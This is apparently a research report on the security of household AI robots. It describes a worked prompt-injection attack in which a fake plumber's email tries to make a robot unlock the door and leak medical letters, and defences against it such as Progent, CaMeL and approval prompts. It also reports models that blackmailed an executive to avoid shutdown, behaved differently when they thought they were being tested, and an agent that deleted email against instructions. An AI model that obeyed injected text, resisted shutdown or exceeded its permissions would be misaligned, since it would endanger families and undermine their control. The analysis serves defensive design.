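A supervisor who receives 109 alerts a day, 100 of them false, will soon start telling people that the alerts are normal. Repeated alerts about the same employee would help the supervisor spot misuse, though less if he spread out his viewing. If the rule is that employees can open a recording only with the customer's consent, the supervisor doesn't have to guess why someone viewed it, because viewing without consent is a violation whatever the reason.

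The settlement required Ring to pay $5.8 million, delete data and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully, and limit human review in future. The FTC later sent 117,044 refunds totalling more than $5.6 million, an average of about $48 each. The money was for a case that covered both spying by staff and break-ins to customers' accounts by outsiders.

#### The ADT technician

Consent does little to protect customers who can't tell what they are agreeing to. Telesforo Aviles installed home security systems in Texas for ADT, an alarm company. He routinely added his own email address to customers' accounts, which let him watch their cameras live. According to *ADT Technician Sentenced for Hacking Home Security Footage* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas, 2021), he told some customers he needed to do this temporarily to test the system, and told others nothing.

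He admitted to opening roughly 200 accounts a total of more than 9,600 times over four and a half years. He noted which homes had attractive women and watched them while they were undressed or having sex. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud and received 52 months in prison.

Aviles added himself as a user through a normal function of the software, not a flaw, and the system then treated him as a member of the household. Any customer could have found him by reading the list of users, but few people check it after the installer leaves. Slashdot, quoting the Dallas Morning News, says a customer finally alerted the company to suspicious activity. ADT told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that it dismissed him as soon as it discovered what he had done.

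The IAPP also describes two lawsuits against ADT. One was brought on behalf of other members of the customers' households, who had been on camera but had no account themselves.

A robot company's installers and repair staff could use the same trick, and it would give them more than a view of the bedroom. In the example household, an extra user with the adults' permissions could unlock the front door. The app should therefore tell everyone in the family when a new user appears, and keep reminding them until that user's access ends.

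### The AI model as an insider

The AI model has the robot's legitimate access all day. One way it could misuse that access is under the control of an attacker, who might steer it with a hidden instruction or take over the robot's computer. *Adding Salt to Pepper* (Giaretta, De Donno and Dragoni, 2018) warned that a hacked robot can act as an insider threat in a private home. The robot does have an insider's access, but the person making the decisions is still an outsider, and the attack ends if the robot's maker blocks the attacker's way in.

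The model might also exceed its authority when nobody has attacked it. Sinha and colleagues classify this as misalignment, meaning behaviour that violates people's values even though the user meant no harm. Suppose an adult tells the robot, "Make sure Mum takes her tablets," and the mother refuses. The robot could tell the adult. It also has the access to search the mother's email for doctor's letters to use as arguments, or to hide the tablets in her food, neither of which the adult asked for.

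The two failures can look identical in the door lock's record, but they need different repairs. A maker could replay the situation many times in a simulation, with and without the suspected email or notice. An email is probably the cause if the robot misbehaves only when it is included, but blocking the sender won't help if the robot misbehaves just as often without it.

Sinha and colleagues also list power seeking, deception and collusion as risks that deserve research, but don't report seeing them in a home. A robot might adopt these behaviours because they are useful for its task, even if nobody trained it to. For example, a cleaning robot might sweep rubbish under the rug, or behave differently when someone is watching.

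The best-known experiments used software agents. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models control of email at invented companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%, although nobody had told them to threaten him. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. These percentages describe models from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced.

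Sceptics object that the scenario was contrived. The inbox contained a threat, a secret and a deadline, and offered few other ways out, so a model trained on fiction might have continued the obvious plot. The researchers acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and said they knew of no such case in real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on scheming AI more broadly, comparing it to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, used weak controls and read human motives into what they saw.

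In the experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. One would expect the opposite if the model had only been playing along with an obvious test. But the researchers did not control which runs fell into which group, and a model's statements about what it believes may be unreliable. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can misuse a mailbox without an attacker's help, but it can't be used to estimate how often one would do so in a family's home.

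An incident in February 2026 was less dramatic but more relevant to households. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to her email. She told it to suggest what to delete and to wait for her approval before acting, but it began deleting messages anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. She believed that her large inbox had made the software compress its record of the conversation and that her instruction had been lost in the process. The account is her own, supported by screenshots. The agent need not have been scheming for this to happen, because it had permission to delete email and the only safeguard was an instruction stored in its memory.

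Neither the experiments nor this incident involved a household robot, but one could fail in the same way if it kept the family's rules only as text in its model's memory. For example, an adult might tell the robot on Monday never to release a second dose without asking. If the model had lost that instruction by Friday, the dispenser would still accept a command to release one.

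## What a hostile party gains from combined access

A hostile party who controls the example household's robot gets all eight grants at once, whether they got in by radio, hid an instruction in an email or already had the app. The grants are more useful together than separately because a serious crime against a home usually requires several conditions to be true at the same time.

Take a burglar who wants to get in quietly. He needs an unlocked door, a disarmed alarm and an empty house. Suppose that at a random time there is a 5% chance that the door is unlocked, a 50% chance that the alarm is off and a 40% chance that nobody is in. These numbers are invented. If the three conditions are independent, his chance of finding all of them is:

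0.05 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 1%

Each grant he controls replaces one of those chances with near certainty:

| Grants the burglar controls | Chance of a quiet entry | Gain over luck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | |
| Alarm | 2% | 1 point |
| Calendar | 2.5% | 1.5 points |
| Lock | 20% | 19 points |
| All three | 100% | 99 points |

The separate gains add up to 21.5 points, less than a quarter of what he gains from having all three. The 100% is an upper limit, since a calendar can be wrong. But the 20% for the lock alone is also too high, because families usually arm the alarm when they go out, so an empty house with the alarm off is rarer than in the calculation.

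Permissions that serve unrelated purposes don't combine in this way. For example, someone who can change the heating and order groceries can do only those two things.

### Which combinations matter

Eight grants form (8 × 7) ÷ 2 = 28 pairs. A pair matters if it allows a harm that neither grant allows alone, or makes that harm much easier. By this test, 15 of the 28 matter:

| What the pair makes possible | Pairs | Number |
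|---|---|---|
| Entry through an unlocked door, at a good time or without an alarm | Lock with alarm, cameras, calendar, email or heating | 5 |
| Forced entry at a good time, without an alarm | Alarm with cameras, calendar, email or heating | 4 |
| Fraud, impersonation or blackmail | Email with shopping, calendar or cameras | 3 |
| Unnoticed interference with the parent's medicine | Dispenser with cameras, calendar or email | 3 |

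Access to email and heating helps an intruder choose when to act, because a hotel booking or a lowered thermostat suggests that the family is away. The calendar and the cameras don't count as a pair because they reveal much the same thing and neither lets an intruder act on it. Some of these decisions are debatable. For example, a thief who wanted the parent's painkillers would count the dispenser and the lock as a pair.

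Email appears in six of the 15 pairs, while the lock and the alarm appear in five each. A family deciding what to connect would probably worry about the lock first, but access to email helps with more of these attacks. The count does not measure how bad each harm is.

Most of the 56 possible combinations of three services give a hostile party little more than the pairs within them. The worst combine the lock and the alarm with a service that reveals when the house is empty. Cameras are the best source for this, because the calendar shows only the family's plans.

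The main attack paths are:

1. Burglary. The calendar shows a weekend away and the cameras confirm that nobody is in. The robot disarms the alarm and unlocks the door, leaving the same records as the plumber's visit.
2. Account takeover. The attacker asks another company to reset an adult's password, and the robot reads the reset message in the mailbox.
3. Blackmail. The cameras supply an embarrassing recording, and the mailbox supplies the names of people who shouldn't see it.
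4. Harm to the parent. The calendar shows when the carer is off, the robot withholds a dose, and a message from an adult's address says that the doctor has changed the prescription.

Account takeover can give an attacker access beyond the eight grants. The robot has no permissions at the family's bank or phone company, but both may send password resets to the same mailbox. Account takeover can also bypass the limits on the other grants. The robot is only allowed to lock and unlock the door, but the adult's own account at the lock company can probably create new entry codes and delete the record of who came in. An attacker who resets that account's password gets those powers too.

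This is harder when a company also sends a code to the customer's phone, as many do, because the robot's email access doesn't cover those codes. It is also harder to hide, because the robot can read and send messages but can't delete them. The reset message stays in the inbox, where the adult may notice it.

### Willison's three-part rule

The best-known rule about dangerous combinations comes from the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an AI agent all three of the following:

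- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry stolen data

The untrusted content brings in the attacker's instruction, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the outward communication delivers that data to the attacker. If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails. Willison gives the example of an email that asks an assistant to forward its user's password-reset messages and then delete them, which is the account takeover described above, attempted with a single message.

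In the example household, email access alone breaks the rule, because the mailbox holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and the robot can send messages from it. Calendar access probably breaks it too, since strangers can send invitations and adding a guest to an entry may send that guest the details.

Willison lists 14 cases of such theft from AI products between April 2023 and February 2025. He says the companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the outward route. But he points out that a company can do this only for its own product, and nobody does it for a mixture of tools that a user has put together. The example household uses such a mixture, and neither its email company nor its lock company can see the other's product.

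Willison's rule is about stealing data, so it misses some of the worst things a robot can do. A robot that meets all of the rule's conditions for safety could still let in a burglar, because a hostile calendar invitation can get it to open the front door without sending private data anywhere. The attack needs only untrusted content and one harmful action. The rule also doesn't cover an attacker who takes over the robot's computer, because that attacker can give orders directly.

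### What a body adds

Even if the family refused to connect the door lock, the robot could still open the front door. Most front doors open by hand from the inside, and 1X advertises a robot that opens doors for guests. The robot's arms are in effect a ninth grant, which the adults never approved separately and can't cancel in the app. Similarly, a robot without the heating grant could still adjust the heating by turning a dial on the wall.

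A hostile party could also use a robot's arms to move objects. Denning and colleagues used a toy robot to hold keys up to a camera, and a stronger robot could push them out through the letterbox. It could also pick up an adult's phone and read a login code, which would remove one of the two obstacles to account takeover.

A robot can also do harm by standing in the wrong place. A heavy one could block a narrow hallway or stand in front of a fixed camera while somebody walks past. It can move its sensors, too. An indoor camera shows the part of the room the owner chose, but a robot can go to the desk, open a drawer and turn over a letter.

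Today's robots would do much of this badly. Figure's robots failed 44% of their trials at household chores. But opening a door from the inside to let a burglar in is easier than making a bed, and an attacker can try again if the robot fails.

Most of the literature on how a hostile party could exploit a robot's combined access is speculative. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) distinguishes attacks on robots from attacks through them, in which a criminal uses a robot's privileged access to a place such as a hospital or a private office. Its examples are hypothetical. In one, a repair shop fixes a domestic robot's arm and also hides a device on its camera to steal card numbers and blackmail the owners.

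In *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Two Artificially Intelligent Humanoids on the Market*, Williams, Kinzler and colleagues examined two real robots, a NAO that cost about $9,000 and a JD that cost $430. Anyone on the same network could watch live video from the NAO without a password. They warned that a robot acting as the central controller of a smart home passes its weaknesses on to the devices it controls. They built a small example with a water sensor but did not test an attack on such a setup.

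### Reconnaissance and timing

The strongest evidence that household cameras are useful to a distant enemy comes from wars. After Russia's missile attack on Kyiv on 2 January 2024, Ukraine's security service, the SSU, said that Russian intelligence had hacked two cameras at residential buildings and that Russia had used them to prepare and adjust its strikes. One camera overlooked a car park. The other was on a balcony, where a residents' association used it to watch the area. The hackers turned the balcony camera to a new angle and streamed its pictures through YouTube. *Ukraine's Security Service blocks webcams hacked by Russians to direct strikes* (Shumilin, 2024) reported the SSU's claim on the day of the attack.

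The SSU also says that since the full-scale invasion began, it has blocked about 10,000 cameras that Russia could have used. Russia is known to have hacked far fewer.

Israeli officials say Iran does the same. Bloomberg Government's *Israeli Officials Warn Iran Is Hijacking Security Cameras to Spy* (2025) quotes a former cybersecurity official saying that Iranians were trying to connect to cameras to find out where their missiles had landed. During the 2026 war, Israel's National Cyber Directorate counted more than 40 cases in which Iranian groups and others hacked private or public cameras for intelligence, according to Ynet's *Iran trying to hack hundreds of thousands of Israeli security cameras*. The "hundreds of thousands" in that headline is an estimate of how many security cameras Israel has.

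Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) reports a rise from 28 February in attempts to break into IP cameras, which it attributes to Iran. The targets were in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus, which had all seen significant missile activity linked to Iran. The overlap suggests a military purpose, but the attempts don't show that any break-in succeeded. These claims, which come from parties to the wars and an Israeli security firm, are good evidence that states want the pictures but weaker evidence that the pictures improve a strike.

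Cameras can help a hostile party choose when to attack. *Connected cameras* (Chatellier, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority, summarises reports that Israeli intelligence used hacked traffic cameras in Tehran to follow movements around Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, in real time. This is said to have helped Israel plan the airstrike that killed him. Ynet credits the story to the Financial Times. A burglar with access to a family's calendar and indoor cameras could similarly learn their routine and choose when to break in.

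Fixed cameras were enough in all of these cases, and none involved a robot. In Kyiv, the hackers could move a camera only by rotating it on its mount.

### Disabling safeguards and keeping access

The best documented attacks on home robots took place in the United States in May 2024. ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) reports that Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television on 24 May when his Ecovacs Deebot X2 began making a noise like a broken radio signal. The app showed that a stranger was using its live camera and remote control. Swenson reset his password and restarted the robot. Almost immediately it moved again, and a voice from its speaker shouted racist abuse in front of his 13-year-old son. Swenson switched the robot off and never used it again.

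On the same day, another X2 chased its owner's dog around a home in Los Angeles while somebody shouted abuse through it. Five days later, slurs came from one in El Paso until its owner unplugged it. ABC News could not establish how many robots the attackers reached.

Ecovacs said that the attacker had probably taken Swenson's password from another website where he used the same one. The app also required a four-digit PIN for the camera and remote control, but two researchers, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke, had shown in December 2023 that an attacker could skip this check because neither the robot nor the server verified the PIN. An attacker could also remotely disable the sound meant to play when somebody watched through the camera.

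The PIN flaw could plausibly explain the hijackings, but nobody has proved that it does. Ecovacs said it had fixed the problem, and Giese replied that the fix was inadequate. *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists a flaw of this type, in which the login is checked only on the user's side. Ecovacs fixed that flaw in its cloud on 17 December 2024, almost seven months after the attack on Swenson's robot.

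The advisory also warns that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of some Ecovacs robots. OECD's *Robot Vacuum Security Breach Exposes Privacy Risks* (2024) records that ABC's journalists had demonstrated this with a consenting owner. The May attackers probably used another method, because they attacked homes hundreds of miles apart within days.

The case shows why persistent access matters. Swenson changed his password, as most people would, but the intruder was back before Swenson had settled on the sofa. ABC News does not explain why the new password failed. The intruder's existing session may have stayed valid, as a refresh token can.

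Combined access makes it harder to lock an attacker out. If the example family changes the password for its lock account, an attacker who can still read the family's email can reset it again. A door code the attacker added or a key they stole would also keep working after the family threw the robot away.

An intruder can stay even longer if nobody notices. Israel had reportedly kept its access to the Tehran cameras for several years, according to Chatellier. Swenson was glad that his hackers had been so loud, because they could have watched his family in silence. Public records of hacked robots probably overrepresent pranksters, because quiet intruders are less likely to be noticed.

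### Entry and impersonation

The best evidence about physical entry is an experiment at two Harvard dormitories, described in *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017). Residents needed a card to get in, and signs told them not to let others follow. In March 2016, the researchers placed a small wheeled robot at the doors. A hidden operator controlled the robot, watched and listened through it, and made it ask passers-by, "Would you let me in?"

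In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies, displayed the branding of an invented delivery company called Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery.

| Robot asking to enter | Let in by people on their own | Let in by groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Posing as a delivery robot | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

People on their own were four times as likely to open the door when the robot carried a box of cookies. One group asked the robot without cookies whether it had a card, got no proper answer and let it in anyway. Participants mentioned that the robot might be a bomb in 15 of the 72 trials, and in 13 of those they helped it through the door. The 72 trials included some in which the robot asked to leave. Some participants may have thought of a bomb only when the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

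The 108 participants were mostly students, and the robot was a novelty. One woman let it in so she could post the video. The experiment had no human intruder for comparison. Booth and colleagues cite an American government test from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed employees into restricted areas of airports in 71 of 75 attempts. A robot may therefore have no advantage over a confident person in getting in, but it does let the intruder stay out of sight, and out of reach if somebody calls a guard.

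The disguise is also the best documented case of impersonation by a robot. Most people in the dormitory let the robot in when it brought cookies, even though they didn't know it. A family's own robot would need no disguise, because the carer and the neighbours already know it. If it told the carer that one of the adults wanted the back door left open for a delivery, she would have little reason to doubt it, especially if she also received a message from the adult's real email address.

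### Many homes at once

An ordinary burglar has to judge from the pavement which homes to target, but an attacker with access to a whole fleet can compare thousands of homes remotely. If someone controls the robots in 10,000 homes, and 2% of those homes are empty this week and have both the lock and the alarm connected, the attacker has 200 homes to choose from.

Distance limits what the attacker can do with the 200 addresses. If the houses were spread evenly over 24 countries, the number Azdoufal's DJI vacuums were in, each country would have about eight. The attacker would need accomplices nearby or a buyer for the addresses. Distance doesn't limit blackmail or account takeover, because nobody has to visit the house.

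Many robots acting at once can also cause harm that no single robot could. Colledanchise imagines a criminal who has autonomous pizzerias deliver 1,000 pizzas to homes near a hospital so that the delivery vehicles block the ambulances. Compromised household robots could similarly strain the electricity supply by turning up the heating in every home on a cold evening.

In documented cases, one person has gained access to a whole fleet, but the people who did so were researchers who reported it. The 2024 hijackers are known to have reached three homes in six days. Many cameras are easy targets. The security engineer Paul Marrapese told the Associated Press, in a report carried by SecurityWeek, that a scan had found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds worldwide.

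### Whether attackers have cheaper means

One could argue that a robot adds little to the danger a household already faces, because a burglar can break a window and a stalker can watch from a parked car without any technical knowledge.

An opportunistic burglar has little reason to learn to attack a robot. He looks for a house with no lights on and a weak door, and if he doesn't find one, walking to the next street is quicker than learning the attack. But he wouldn't need any technical skill if somebody with access to a fleet of robots sold him a list of empty houses and opened the doors for him.

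The argument fails for remote attackers, because a blackmailer in another country can't break a window. It would be easier for them to hack the family's email account, which would give them the account takeover without any robot, but not pictures from the bedroom or a way to physically act inside the house.

It also fails for attackers who work on a large scale. Most of their effort goes into finding a flaw, and they have to find it only once:

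effort per home = effort to develop the attack ÷ number of homes + effort spent on each home

If an attack takes 500 hours to develop, it is far too much work for burgling one home. Spread over 10,000 homes, the development time is three minutes per home.

Attackers with a particular target care less about cost and more about getting in unnoticed. States that have satellites and drones also hack cameras, which is cheaper. Chatellier says street-level cameras show building entrances, guards and passing vehicles from an angle that aircraft can't offer. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* adds that an intelligence agency can buy the same camera model as its target and pay experts to look for unknown flaws. It could do the same with a household robot owned by a minister or a general.

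It is harder to judge what an ordinary stalker would gain by hacking the robot. A former partner who still has the app can use the robot without hacking it. A stranger would probably find it easier to follow the victim or hide a tracking device in their car, but a tracker can't show the inside of the house or unlock the door, as a hacked robot could.

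## Limiting what the robot may do

Most of the attacks described so far do more harm because the robot has more authority than its current job needs. Makers and services can use six main designs to narrow that authority in advance. These designs stop different attacks, as one example will show.

An adult again says, "Let the plumber in at three," and the robot searches the mailbox for the confirmation. This time the mailbox also contains a message from a burglar that appears to come from the plumber's firm. The message has three parts:

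- an instruction to forward the parent's medical letters to an outside address
- an instruction to disarm the alarm and unlock the front door at two in the morning
- a false statement that the usual plumber is ill, with a description of the man coming instead, who is the burglar's accomplice

The part about the accomplice contains no instruction, only a lie, and it turns out to be the hardest to stop.

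### Credentials for one job

The example household's lock credential works at any hour. A narrower one would cover one device, one action and one period, such as unlocking the front door once between 2:45 and 3:30 that afternoon. When the adult makes the request, the maker's server would get this credential from the lock company. The robot would present it when the plumber rings, and the lock company would check that the command is within the credential's limits.

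The burglar's night-time instruction now fails even if the robot follows it, because the lock company checks the robot's permission. It would also fail if the burglar had root access to the robot, as long as the robot couldn't request a wider credential for itself. If the robot's email credential only permits reading, the robot can't forward the medical letters, but it can still read the whole mailbox. The accomplice still gets in, because he rings at three, when the robot is allowed to unlock the door.

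OAuth already has extensions for much of this. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists some that restrict a token to one service, record whom a program is acting for, or attach details to a request. These extensions help a household only if the robot's maker and the service both support them.

It is harder to decide how narrow each credential should be. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that finer scopes will never be enough, because the right limit often depends on information that appears only during the task. If a user asks an AI agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, nobody can write the amount into a scope beforehand. In their system, PAuth, the request itself defines the permission:

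1. The user's app sends the request to each service involved.
2. Each service uses a language model to translate the request into the command it should expect.
3. The agent starts the task. When a service supplies a value, such as the balance, it signs a record of where the value came from, so the agent can't alter it.
4. The service that receives the agent's command compares it with the expected one. If the balance is $400, the service accepts a payment of $100, but asks the user about a payment of $101.

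PAuth doesn't rely on the agent's honesty, so in principle it would work even on a robot with malware. But the lock company would need a language model and would have to receive the family's request. Sharma and colleagues also assume that the request is unambiguous and that the user reviews it carefully. "Let the plumber in at three" doesn't mention the alarm, so the alarm company might not expect a command to disarm it and might have to ask the adult.

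### A checker outside the AI model

Trusting the AI model instead to use no more authority than it needs is risky, because models are unreliable at this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 AI agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. A tool is a function the model can call to do one thing, such as sending an email.

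Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a separate program between the model and its tools. For the plumber's visit, it would work like this:

1. A language model reads the adult's request and writes a list of permitted actions, such as reading today's calendar and unlocking the front door at three.
2. When the robot proposes an action, ordinary code compares the action and its details with the list. It refuses anything that isn't there.
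3. As the robot learns more, the language model can propose changes to the list. Once the calendar gives the name of the plumber's firm, for example, it might limit the email search to that firm.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, works out whether the new list permits anything that the old one did not. If it doesn't, the change takes effect immediately. If it does, somebody has to approve it.

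Between approvals, the robot's authority can therefore only stay the same or shrink. If A(P) is the set of actions that list P permits, then:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

The burglar's message may fool the robot into trying to forward the medical letters, but sending email isn't on the list of permitted actions. The message may also fool the language model that maintains the list, but adding permission to send email would expand the list, and expansions need approval. An attempt to unlock the door at two in the morning fails for the same reason. The accomplice still gets in at three, because the list permits the robot to unlock the door then.

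*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's protection depends on its rules, which people can write incorrectly, and that hostile text could lead the update step to relax them. The approval requirement is meant to prevent the second problem. In Progent's tests, only 6% of updates needed approval, so a person would have few questions to answer. But it doesn't help if the first list already allows too much, which is more likely when the user's request is vague.

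The checker is safer on a separate computer that also holds the credentials, because the robot then cannot bypass it. If the checker runs on the robot's own computer, an intruder with root access can switch it off.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that checks a robot's physical plans. Its designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone. A language model combines these rules with the robot's map of its surroundings to produce specific limits, such as not driving into the part of a room where someone is standing. This model is not given the user's request, so the request can't weaken the limits. Ordinary code then tests the robot's plan against the limits and replaces any plan that breaks them.

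RoboGuard's failures came from the language model producing the wrong limits. To set the right ones, the model had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. The rules in its tests covered privacy, injury and hazardous areas, so it wouldn't have stopped the burglar's accomplice unless somebody had added a rule about visitors.

### Keeping hostile text away from the planner

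With Progent, the model that plans the robot's actions still reads the burglar's message. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents that model from ever reading it. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and extends it.

The first model, the planner, receives the adult's request but no emails. It writes a short program that lists the steps in order, leaving blanks for information it doesn't have yet, such as the visitor's description. The second model reads the emails and fills in the blanks, but it can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. A policy checks the labels before each action and permits or refuses it.

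Neither of the burglar's instructions works against this design. The planner never reads them, and the second model can only fill in a blank. Even if the burglar fools the second model completely, the program has no step for forwarding letters or opening the door at night.

The false description of the accomplice can still fill a blank. CaMeL labels the description as coming from an outside email, so a policy could stop the robot from unlocking the door based on it. But the real plumber's confirmation is also an outside email, so the same policy would keep him out too. To tell the two emails apart, the robot needs other evidence, such as a sender's address that the firm has used before.

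A fixed plan also works poorly when the email contains the task. If one of the adults asks the robot to do the jobs in an email from the other, the planner can't determine in advance which tools the robot will need. Progent handles this better because its list can grow with approval.

CaMeL has another weakness, which matters more in a house than in an office. It checks each action only when the program reaches it, so it might let the robot disarm the alarm and then refuse to unlock the door, leaving the house with its alarm off. Its policies also have no natural way to require something later in the program. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before it starts, with rules written in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. The plumber's visit needs this one:

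Always (disarm the alarm ⇒ Eventually (rearm the alarm))

If any route through the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows that route to the planner, which tries to repair the program. Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven unsafe programs for an office that handles computer break-ins. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL couldn't express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often anyone would need it. Checking a program in advance also can't establish whether the robot will succeed in rearming the alarm.

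A household robot also remembers things, so if it saves the false description on Monday, that may affect a different request on Friday, when nobody is thinking about the email. *SPA* (2026) extends plan-first designs to assistants that reuse stored results in later requests.

### Withholding one ability per session

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule that developers can apply without building a new system. Until software can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta recommends that an AI agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

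- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

A new session starts with none of the earlier text in the model's input. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and must have supervision, either by a person or through some other reliable check.

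The rule draws on Willison's three-part rule but covers more than data theft. It applies when an email makes the robot open the front door, because the lock is a sensitive system and unlocking it changes its state.

Meta suggests several ways for an email assistant to comply. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work with test data, which removes B. Or a person could approve each message before it goes out, which restricts C.

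The robot could handle the plumber's visit in two sessions. In the first, it reads the mailbox but cannot unlock the door or send email. In the second, it can unlock the door but reads no outside text. The handoff between them is the weak point, because a written summary from the first session might contain the burglar's instructions. The first session should therefore pass on only something like a time or a name.

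The rule is hard to apply strictly to a home robot. Even without access to the mailbox, the robot hears visitors and the television, sees private rooms and can move things with its hands. It has all three properties nearly all the time, so the rule would require supervision for almost everything the robot does. Meta acknowledges that some uses fit the rule badly, especially background work where asking a person would be disruptive. It also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance because a user confirms a warning without thinking. Meta gives no test results for the rule.

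### Asking a person

The robot can also ask one of the adults before it does anything risky. The app shows the proposed action, the adult taps "yes" or "no", and the robot continues or stops. This would completely defeat the burglar's message if the adult read every question carefully and could recognise a lie.

An adult who is asked to approve the robot's actions should notice something wrong with a request to send medical letters to an unknown address or to unlock the door at two in the morning. An accomplice posing as an expected visitor is much harder to catch. If the adult is expecting a plumber at three o'clock, and the app reports at that time that the plumber has arrived and asks whether to open the door, the adult will probably say yes.

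The best data on how carefully people read such questions come from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this isn't necessarily careless. But in an experiment Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and one request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

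Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to explain why it was replacing most such questions with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care over their own front door. However, the testers were professionals, whereas the robot would be asking an adult who is busy at work. The drop over a session is the most worrying result for a household, because a robot will ask questions for years.

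Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the permission request didn't explain what the action would do. Some cases involved both.

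The robot could ask for approval of a whole plan instead of asking before each use of a service. If it asked each time, the plumber's visit would need six approvals: to read the calendar, search the mailbox, disarm the alarm, unlock the door, lock it and rearm the alarm. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with security, but they suggest that people read the plans.

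A good question would also say where its information came from. For example, the app could tell the adult that the description of today's plumber came from an address that has never written to the family. That would give the adult a reason to phone the firm, which would be the accomplice's first real obstacle. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions and their combined consequences. This could help if an attacker splits an attack into harmless-looking steps, such as asking to disarm the alarm at ten and unlock the door at eleven.

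In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its performance didn't decline during a session. But it missed the other 11%, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In a household, it would make sense for software to check routine actions and for an adult to review only a few serious ones, such as opening the door to a stranger.

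### Separate permissions for each person

The designs so far treat the household as one user. A robot that four people talk to also needs to know who is asking. The example household might choose these rules:

| Person | Front door | Indoor cameras | Shopping | Medicine dispenser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either adult | Lock and unlock | View, except in the parent's room | Order anything | Release a dose that is due |
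| Parent | Lock and unlock | Switch off in her own room | Order groceries | Release a dose that is due |
| Carer | Unlock during her visits | None | None | Release a dose that is due, during her visits |
| Guest | None | None | None | None |

When somebody makes a request, the robot identifies the speaker, looks up their permissions and combines them with the other limits:

permitted actions = the robot's credentials ∩ the speaker's permissions ∩ what the task needs

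The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. For example, the carer can't order from the shop, even though the robot has a shopping credential and could easily place the order.

This fails if the robot mistakes one person for another. A guest can also get around the rules through someone with more authority. Suppose a guest asks the robot to add a gift card to the shopping list, which seems harmless, and an adult later says, "Order everything on the list." The robot buys the gift card with the adult's permission and so becomes a confused deputy again. To prevent this, the robot would have to record who added each item.

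People in the same house also disagree. Progent can combine rules from several parties, such as a company, a developer and a user, by ranking them. The highest-ranked rule that explicitly allows or forbids an action applies. If the adults rank first and have a rule that allows the cameras everywhere, the parent's rule limiting them in her own room has no effect. Her rule would have to rank above theirs, but in most homes the adults who administer the robot would set the ranking. Confirmation has the same problem, because an abusive administrator would be approving his own requests.

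Progent's benchmarks don't include people who disagree with each other, so they provide no evidence about whether ranked rules would work in a family.

### Filters used alone

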